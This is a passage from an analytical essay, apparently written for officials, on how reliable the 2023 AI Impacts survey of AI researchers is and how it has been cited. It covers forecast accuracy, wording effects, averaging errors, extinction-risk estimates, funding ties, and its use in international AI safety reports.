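| Simple office tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
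| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters' benchmark predictions were mostly good, but their revenue predictions were off by a factor of two, and they expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so good forecasts for the coming year don't show whose date for HLMI is right.

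Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of AI progress. The scenario *AI 2027* describes AI surpassing people at everything within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, checked its predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

These forecasts were not part of the 2023 survey, but its respondents have made the same kind of error on programming and mathematics, where AI reached several milestones years before they predicted. A reader could reasonably move their forecasts for that sort of work earlier. It is much less clear how far to move the forecast for HLMI, which also depends on physical work.

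### Do researchers have settled views to measure?

The two ways of asking about HLMI gave dates 17 years apart, and the effect was more striking for some occupations. When asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073, the median respondent said 90%. When asked instead for the year in which the chance would reach 90%, at least 85% of respondents named a year before 2073, according to Adamczewski.

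Grace and colleagues acknowledge that if a seemingly unimportant change in wording moves the answers a lot, even the average answer to any one question may be a poor guide to the truth. Combining the two forms prevents one wording from deciding the result, but it doesn't remove the error. At least one of the two groups was 8.5 years or more away from the best available forecast for HLMI in 2023, whatever that forecast was, and it may not have been between the two groups' answers.

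Researchers did have some views about the future of AI. Respondents from different conferences agreed closely about which tasks AI would be able to do first, and in three separate surveys those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those from North America. These patterns would not have appeared if people had been making numbers up on the spot. Most respondents seem to have had a fairly firm idea of the order of events but only a vague idea of the dates.

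### What can an average of people who disagree tell us?

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls the worry this raised about what "expert" means if experts can differ so much. The same worry applies to this survey, in which the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 30% to 90% that a retail salesperson's job could be automated by 2043.

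Grace and colleagues agree that such wide disagreement limits how many respondents can be close to the truth. But individuals can be badly wrong while their average is nearly right, provided that their errors point in different directions. Suppose *N* people each give a date that is typically σ years off, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The typical error of their average is then

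σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *N*)

The table uses a σ of 30 years and compares uncorrelated errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.25. The largest group is the size of the survey's HLMI sample.

| People averaged | Typical error if errors are unrelated | Typical error if the correlation is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 9.5 years | 17.1 years |
| 100 | 3.0 years | 15.2 years |
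| 1,714 | 0.7 years | 15.0 years |

With unrelated errors, 1,714 people would get the date almost exactly right. With a fairly modest correlation, they do no better than four people whose errors are unrelated, and inviting thousands more would achieve nothing. (The survey averaged probabilities and not dates, but shared errors limit both kinds of average.)

Disagreement is therefore the less serious problem, because averaging removes much of it. Errors that respondents share remain, and they don't show up as disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a large gain. But the median still underestimated the pace of AI progress, because nearly everyone had underestimated it.

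The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology, which mentions the AI Impacts survey by name. They see no reason why averaging forecasts should help if most forecasters have the same biases. In their view, people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and colleagues then reinforce that belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful will also find it easier to imagine it doing terrible harm.

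This plausibly explains why researchers might overestimate the risk of extinction. But if researchers generally exaggerated AI's power, they should have predicted too much progress, and on the forecasts scored so far they predicted too little. This weakens the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give for their claim, but doesn't refute the claim itself, which is only about extinction.

### Can anyone check a probability of extinction?

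Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument would apply even to unbiased forecasters. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement. Insurers have past cases of car accidents. Astronomers can use physics and data from thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a large one should occur. Human extinction from AI has no close precedent, and there is no theory we can use to calculate its probability.

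A good forecasting record doesn't help much either, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that she never goes below 1%, so she would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. If the two forecast different events, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one came out ahead on the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. The comparison is less noisy if both answer the same questions, but by a rough calculation it would still take about 100,000 forecasts.

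Tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought the various catastrophes were, so even a well-documented record of forecasting accuracy gives little reason to prefer an estimate of 5% to one of 0.4%.

Tim van Erven objects that the survey asked about extinction without naming a mechanism, but naming one might only have inflated the answers, as it may have done in the question about losing control. Dietterich objects that some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher takes for granted. That objection is fair for the question on HLMI's overall impact, but the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment did not include that assumption, and their medians were no lower.

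Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore averages from surveys of researchers, and they oppose restricting AI development based on them. A reader replied under their essay that the uncertainty also applies to their own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this kind of objection by arguing that the burden of proof lies with people who want to limit others' freedom, which is a political principle that no survey could settle.

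Grace claims less for the numbers than her critics suggest. The survey showed that some people who work in AI do worry about extinction. People had often said that none did, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. She told New Scientist that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was much more telling than the exact percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to estimates meant only to signal that some experts take the risk seriously, though they doubt that putting a number on it helps.

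### Do the funders and authors have a stake?

Scientific American reported in early 2024 that AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of effective altruism. The movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and it increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, told the magazine that more and more people were reconsidering whether effective altruism should "set the agenda" for the AI industry and its regulation.

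The connections go beyond money. New Scientist introduced Grace as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for decades. The journal article's acknowledgments list several dozen people who helped, including Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism; Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute published the 2023 letter calling for a pause; and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety.

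Grace replies in the FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any donor. She adds that the team paid much of what it raised to respondents to reduce nonresponse bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then bias the results for a donor. She also told Scientific American that she had written "one of the best pieces" on the counterarguments to extinction from AI, and that beliefs within AI Impacts vary more than people think.

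Public data and a preregistered plan are a good answer to the charge of deliberate slanting, but they can't correct for questions that nobody asked. Researchers' stake in a subject can affect which questions they include, even without any dishonesty. People who think extinction from AI is an important question will ask about it, and this team asked about it in four different ways. The team also listed eleven worrying scenarios and no hopeful ones.

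The questionnaire did, however, give respondents many chances to disagree with the team that wrote it, and many did. Over half, for example, attributed people's concerns about AI largely to misunderstanding, and the team published that result. The funding is a reason to look closely at which questions the team chose and which results it put in the abstract, but there is no evidence that the funding changed respondents' answers.

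### Older complaints and peer review

Some objections that still circulate began with the 2022 survey. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin disputes the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of extinction, arguing that only 4% of those invited had answered the question. That 4% matches the 2022 question about losing control of AI, which 162 of the roughly 4,300 people reached by the survey answered.

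Sundin was right that a sweeping claim rested on few people, and the median for the more general question that year was only 5%. But the survey's response rate was 17%. The 4% figure was lower because the researchers put the question to only a random subset of respondents. Calculated the same way, the figure for the control question in 2023 is under 4%, though 661 people answered it. That is enough for a fairly precise estimate of respondents' views, but not necessarily of the views of the 85% who never replied.

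Critics could also point out that the 2022 results appeared online without peer review. Grace answered that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had reviewed the nearly identical 2016 survey, and that formal review is slow and costly for results that people want quickly. The 2022 results have since passed review as part of the 2025 article in the same journal. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, was the editor responsible for the article.

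Peer review means specialists outside the team found the methods and reporting good enough to publish. It doesn't make the forecasts more likely to come true, because reviewers can't predict 2047 any better than anyone else. The reviewers also missed at least one error, a contradiction between the two tables on thought and worry.

### Forecast, opinion or change of opinion?

Nearly all of these objections apply to using the survey to predict when HLMI will arrive. The averaged curve is a reasonable starting point for someone with no prior view, but the date at which it reaches 50% could easily be wrong by decades. More recent forecasts and evidence of what AI can already do should quickly outweigh it. The extinction figures are even weaker as forecasts, because nobody can score them or show that the respondents are good at estimating such things.

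For someone who wants to know what AI researchers thought, it hardly matters that the respondents weren't trained forecasters. A poll can accurately measure doctors' opinion of a new drug even if the drug later fails. The respondents' disagreement is part of what the survey found. The effects of wording do matter, because they limit how precisely anyone can describe opinions this vague. The median probability given for extinction or disempowerment, for example, was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. For this purpose, the greatest uncertainty is whether the researchers who didn't reply had the same views.

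Comparisons between survey years are the most reliable. If the form of a question makes every date ten years too late in both 2022 and 2023, subtracting one date from the other removes the error. Subtraction also removes any steady bias from the authors' outlook or from worried people replying more often. The comparison fails only if one of these biases changed between surveys, which is harder to rule out because ChatGPT was released in that period.

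Even when researchers' opinions really change, their forecasts may not become more accurate. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' next survey, in December 2024, researchers' median date for AI solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem was about 2054. The 2023 forecast was 2050. Few people answer each task question, so the four-year difference may be due to chance, but the answers did not indicate what AI would do in mathematics less than two years later.

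## How have governments and advocates used the survey?

Three reports written for governments cite the survey in their discussions of losing control of AI, but none quotes a number from it. Most academic articles that quote a number give the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and leave out the 2116 date for full automation of labor (FAOL).

### The international safety reports

The three reports belong to one series, a shared scientific review of advanced AI that governments agreed to support at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since. Independent experts write the review, so it doesn't state any government's policy, and it doesn't recommend particular laws.

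The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) appeared first, in May 2024. It cites the survey to help explain why worries about losing control of AI had become more prominent: some researchers now thought highly capable AI agents could arrive sooner than previously expected. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January 2025, makes the same point in almost the same words.

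The survey supports this well, since the combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. "Some researchers" understates a shift in the whole sample's average, but the caution is reasonable because each survey had new respondents, so the results can't show who changed their minds. Both reports also cite a written statement that Bengio gave to a US Senate forum in 2023. The survey is stronger evidence, because one scientist's statement can't show how common a view is.

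The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, cites the survey and Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to support its statement that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how severe it could be. It attributes the renewed worry to improvements in AI, not to researchers' forecasts.

The survey is good evidence that AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe from losing control of AI is, but weaker evidence that they disagree about how severe the consequences of losing control would be. Respondents estimated the chance that an inability to control AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their 661 answers had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, and about half were below 10%. Someone who answered 2% might have thought that people would keep control, or that they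 would lose it without consequences that severe.

None of the three reports cites the survey in its section on how fast AI will improve, although much of the survey was about dates. They also don't use it to show how many experts hold each view about loss of control. According to the first two, some experts find loss of control implausible, some find it likely, and some think it unlikely or only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is a safe summary, but an official reading it can't tell whether the "likely" group is 2% or 40% of the field.

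The survey could have narrowed that down, though not precisely, because its question had no deadline and the 2025 report concerns loss of control in the next several years. The interim report also gives a reason for holding back: expert opinion "can provide alternative guidance, but it cannot replace research".

Later documents build on these summaries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from June 2025, quotes the safety report to show that experts disagree about loss of control. It then cites the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, which many leading researchers and company heads had signed. Because people chose whether to sign, the statement can't show how common the view is among their colleagues. The survey would have been better evidence of this, even though 85% of the people it contacted didn't respond.

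### Which numbers do people repeat?

Adamczewski took his 20 articles from the first two pages of Google Scholar results for works citing the January 2024 preprint. Besides the two dates, he noted any other survey numbers in the articles.

| What the article quoted | Articles |
|---|---|
| No numbers | 11 |
| The HLMI date only | 6 |
| Both the HLMI and FAOL dates | 1 |
| The FAOL date only | 0 |
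| The extinction figures only | 1 |
| Forecasts for two of the 39 tasks | 1 |

More than half of the articles used the survey as a general reference, much as the safety reports do. All six writers who gave a single date chose the same one. If writers were equally likely to choose either date, this would happen only about 3% of the time, so even this small sample suggests a real preference.

The count is limited because Google Scholar doesn't rank results at random and two of the 20 entries look like versions of the same article. All 20 date from 2024, and most are academic works. Two have titles that are directly about government. An article on how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI-related security threats gave none of the survey's figures, and one on technology regulation gave only the extinction figures.

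Grace and colleagues may have encouraged the preference for HLMI by putting its date first in the preprint's abstract and noting there that it was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The date also falls within many readers' working lives, which makes it more useful to someone arguing that AI is urgent.

Early press coverage did not always report the extinction figures accurately. The technology news site VentureBeat gave both the 2047 and 2116 dates, but reported that respondents saw "at least a 10% chance" of AI causing severe disempowerment or even extinction. Only 41% to 51% of respondents gave an answer that high, depending on the question. Later in the article, VentureBeat reported more accurately that roughly half of respondents gave a chance above 10%.

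The same article describes respondents as close to evenly split on whether AI's effects would be good or bad, citing the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones and the 58% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. But nearly half of the 68% are also among the 58%, so the two groups aren't opposing camps.

### Arguments for and against regulation

The survey didn't ask whether governments should regulate AI, so nobody can accurately quote its respondents as being for or against a law.

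Advocates of regulation can fairly point out that many researchers gave extinction or disempowerment a substantial probability, and that 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more. The second figure is a better argument for funding research than for restricting companies. Neither figure shows support for a pause. Only 35% of respondents preferred slower progress, and the survey had no question about stopping.

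Someone arguing against regulation could cite the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, or the forecast of a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116. Quoting that date without the 2047 forecast for high-level machine intelligence is as selective as quoting 2047 alone. The forecast for full automation also gave a 10% chance by 2037, which is early enough to matter for decisions about schools and pensions.

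People can cite the disagreement among researchers to argue for early preparation or against restrictions. The 2025 safety report treats uncertainty about loss of control as a reason to consider preparing early, because safety research takes time and waiting for clear evidence might not leave enough. It adds that policymakers should weigh the downsides of preparing for a danger that may never arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, argue in their 2024 essay that such uncertain estimates shouldn't justify restrictions.

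That essay discusses the survey by name in an argument against restrictions. On the other side, people were circulating a claim from the 2022 survey that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of extinction, and Sundin was responding to it. These examples don't show which side cites the surveys more. Adamczewski's count covers scholarly articles, not testimony to legislators or campaign material.

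The claim Sundin disputed is also easy to attribute to the wrong survey. In 2023, too, about half of those who answered the question about losing control gave a probability of at least 10%, so the claim fits either year's results. Unless a writer gives the year, readers can't tell whether the claim is based on 162 answers or 661.

### How to quote it accurately

Most misquotations leave out a condition or turn a description of people's answers into a prediction. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, left out disempowerment when citing one of the extinction figures. The table pairs some loose versions with more accurate ones.

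| Loose version | What is wrong with it | Closer version |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers agree that there is a 5% risk of extinction | Answers varied enormously, and the question included disempowerment | The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| AI researchers say the risk is at least 10% | It turns a share of respondents into a forecast by all of them | Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least 10% |
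| AI will outperform people at everything by 2047 | It turns an even chance into a prediction and omits the later date | The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation |
| The latest survey expects human-level AI by 2060 | That date comes from the 2022 survey | The 2022 survey gave 2060, and the 2023 survey gave 2047 |

A careful official could cover the main results in two sentences:

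The October 2023 survey received answers from 15% of the AI researchers it reached. Assuming science continued undisrupted, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance for every occupation by 2116. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or 10% depending on the question's wording, but individual answers varied widely.

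These sentences are long because each condition changes what the numbers mean. An official who needs a shorter version should omit one result entirely and keep the conditions on the other. For example, omitting the dates would be better than giving 2047 without its conditions.

To describe timing more briefly, Adamczewski suggests writing that surveyed experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. He adds that the years can be rounded to 2050 and 2100 without losing anything of value. This wording avoids a single date, but the years come from his own way of combining the HLMI and FAOL answers. The journal article by Grace and colleagues gives different years, so his reanalysis is the source to cite for these.

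### Have newer documents moved on?

The 2026 safety report relies on other sources for timing. Its section on AI capabilities looks ahead to 2030 and draws on trends in computing power, on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and on forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute. It also includes four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which considers them all plausible: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

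This choice makes sense for a report with that horizon, because the survey's headline dates are for machines that can do everything, and an official planning for 2030 mostly needs to know what AI will do before then. The newer forecasts can also cover narrower questions. In one pilot study, for example, people estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

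But the newer sources have also become outdated quickly. The report, published in February 2026, cites research in which AI could complete half-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. If the trend continued, AI would complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027. METR's 3.1-hour result came in May 2026. The report also cites experts who gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 75% accuracy on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030. By September 2026, the best score on FrontierMath was 94%, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same problems.

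Some official work sets aside the question of when human-level AI might arrive. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, an April 2026 White House chapter on the economics of AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to create artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. It cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that AI able to perform all human tasks would lead to explosive growth. It then treats AGI as generally outside its scope and focuses on narrower systems.

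That makes the analysis more manageable, but the survey's results are a reason to extend it soon. The combined forecast gave a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031, and HLMI is close to what Hanson describes. Even if the real chance is only 10%, a government would normally want some analysis of an event that could transform the economy within five years.

Officials interested in economic effects now have a more suitable source than the AI Impacts survey. The Forecasting Research Institute produced *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* with co-authors from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. It reports forecasts made between October 2025 and February 2026 by 69 prominent economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public. AI Impacts surveyed far more AI researchers, but those researchers have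 no special knowledge of wages or growth.

The 2023 survey remains useful to officials who want to know what a large number of AI researchers thought at the time. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey is a better starting point for current opinion, though it also came before two years of rapid progress.
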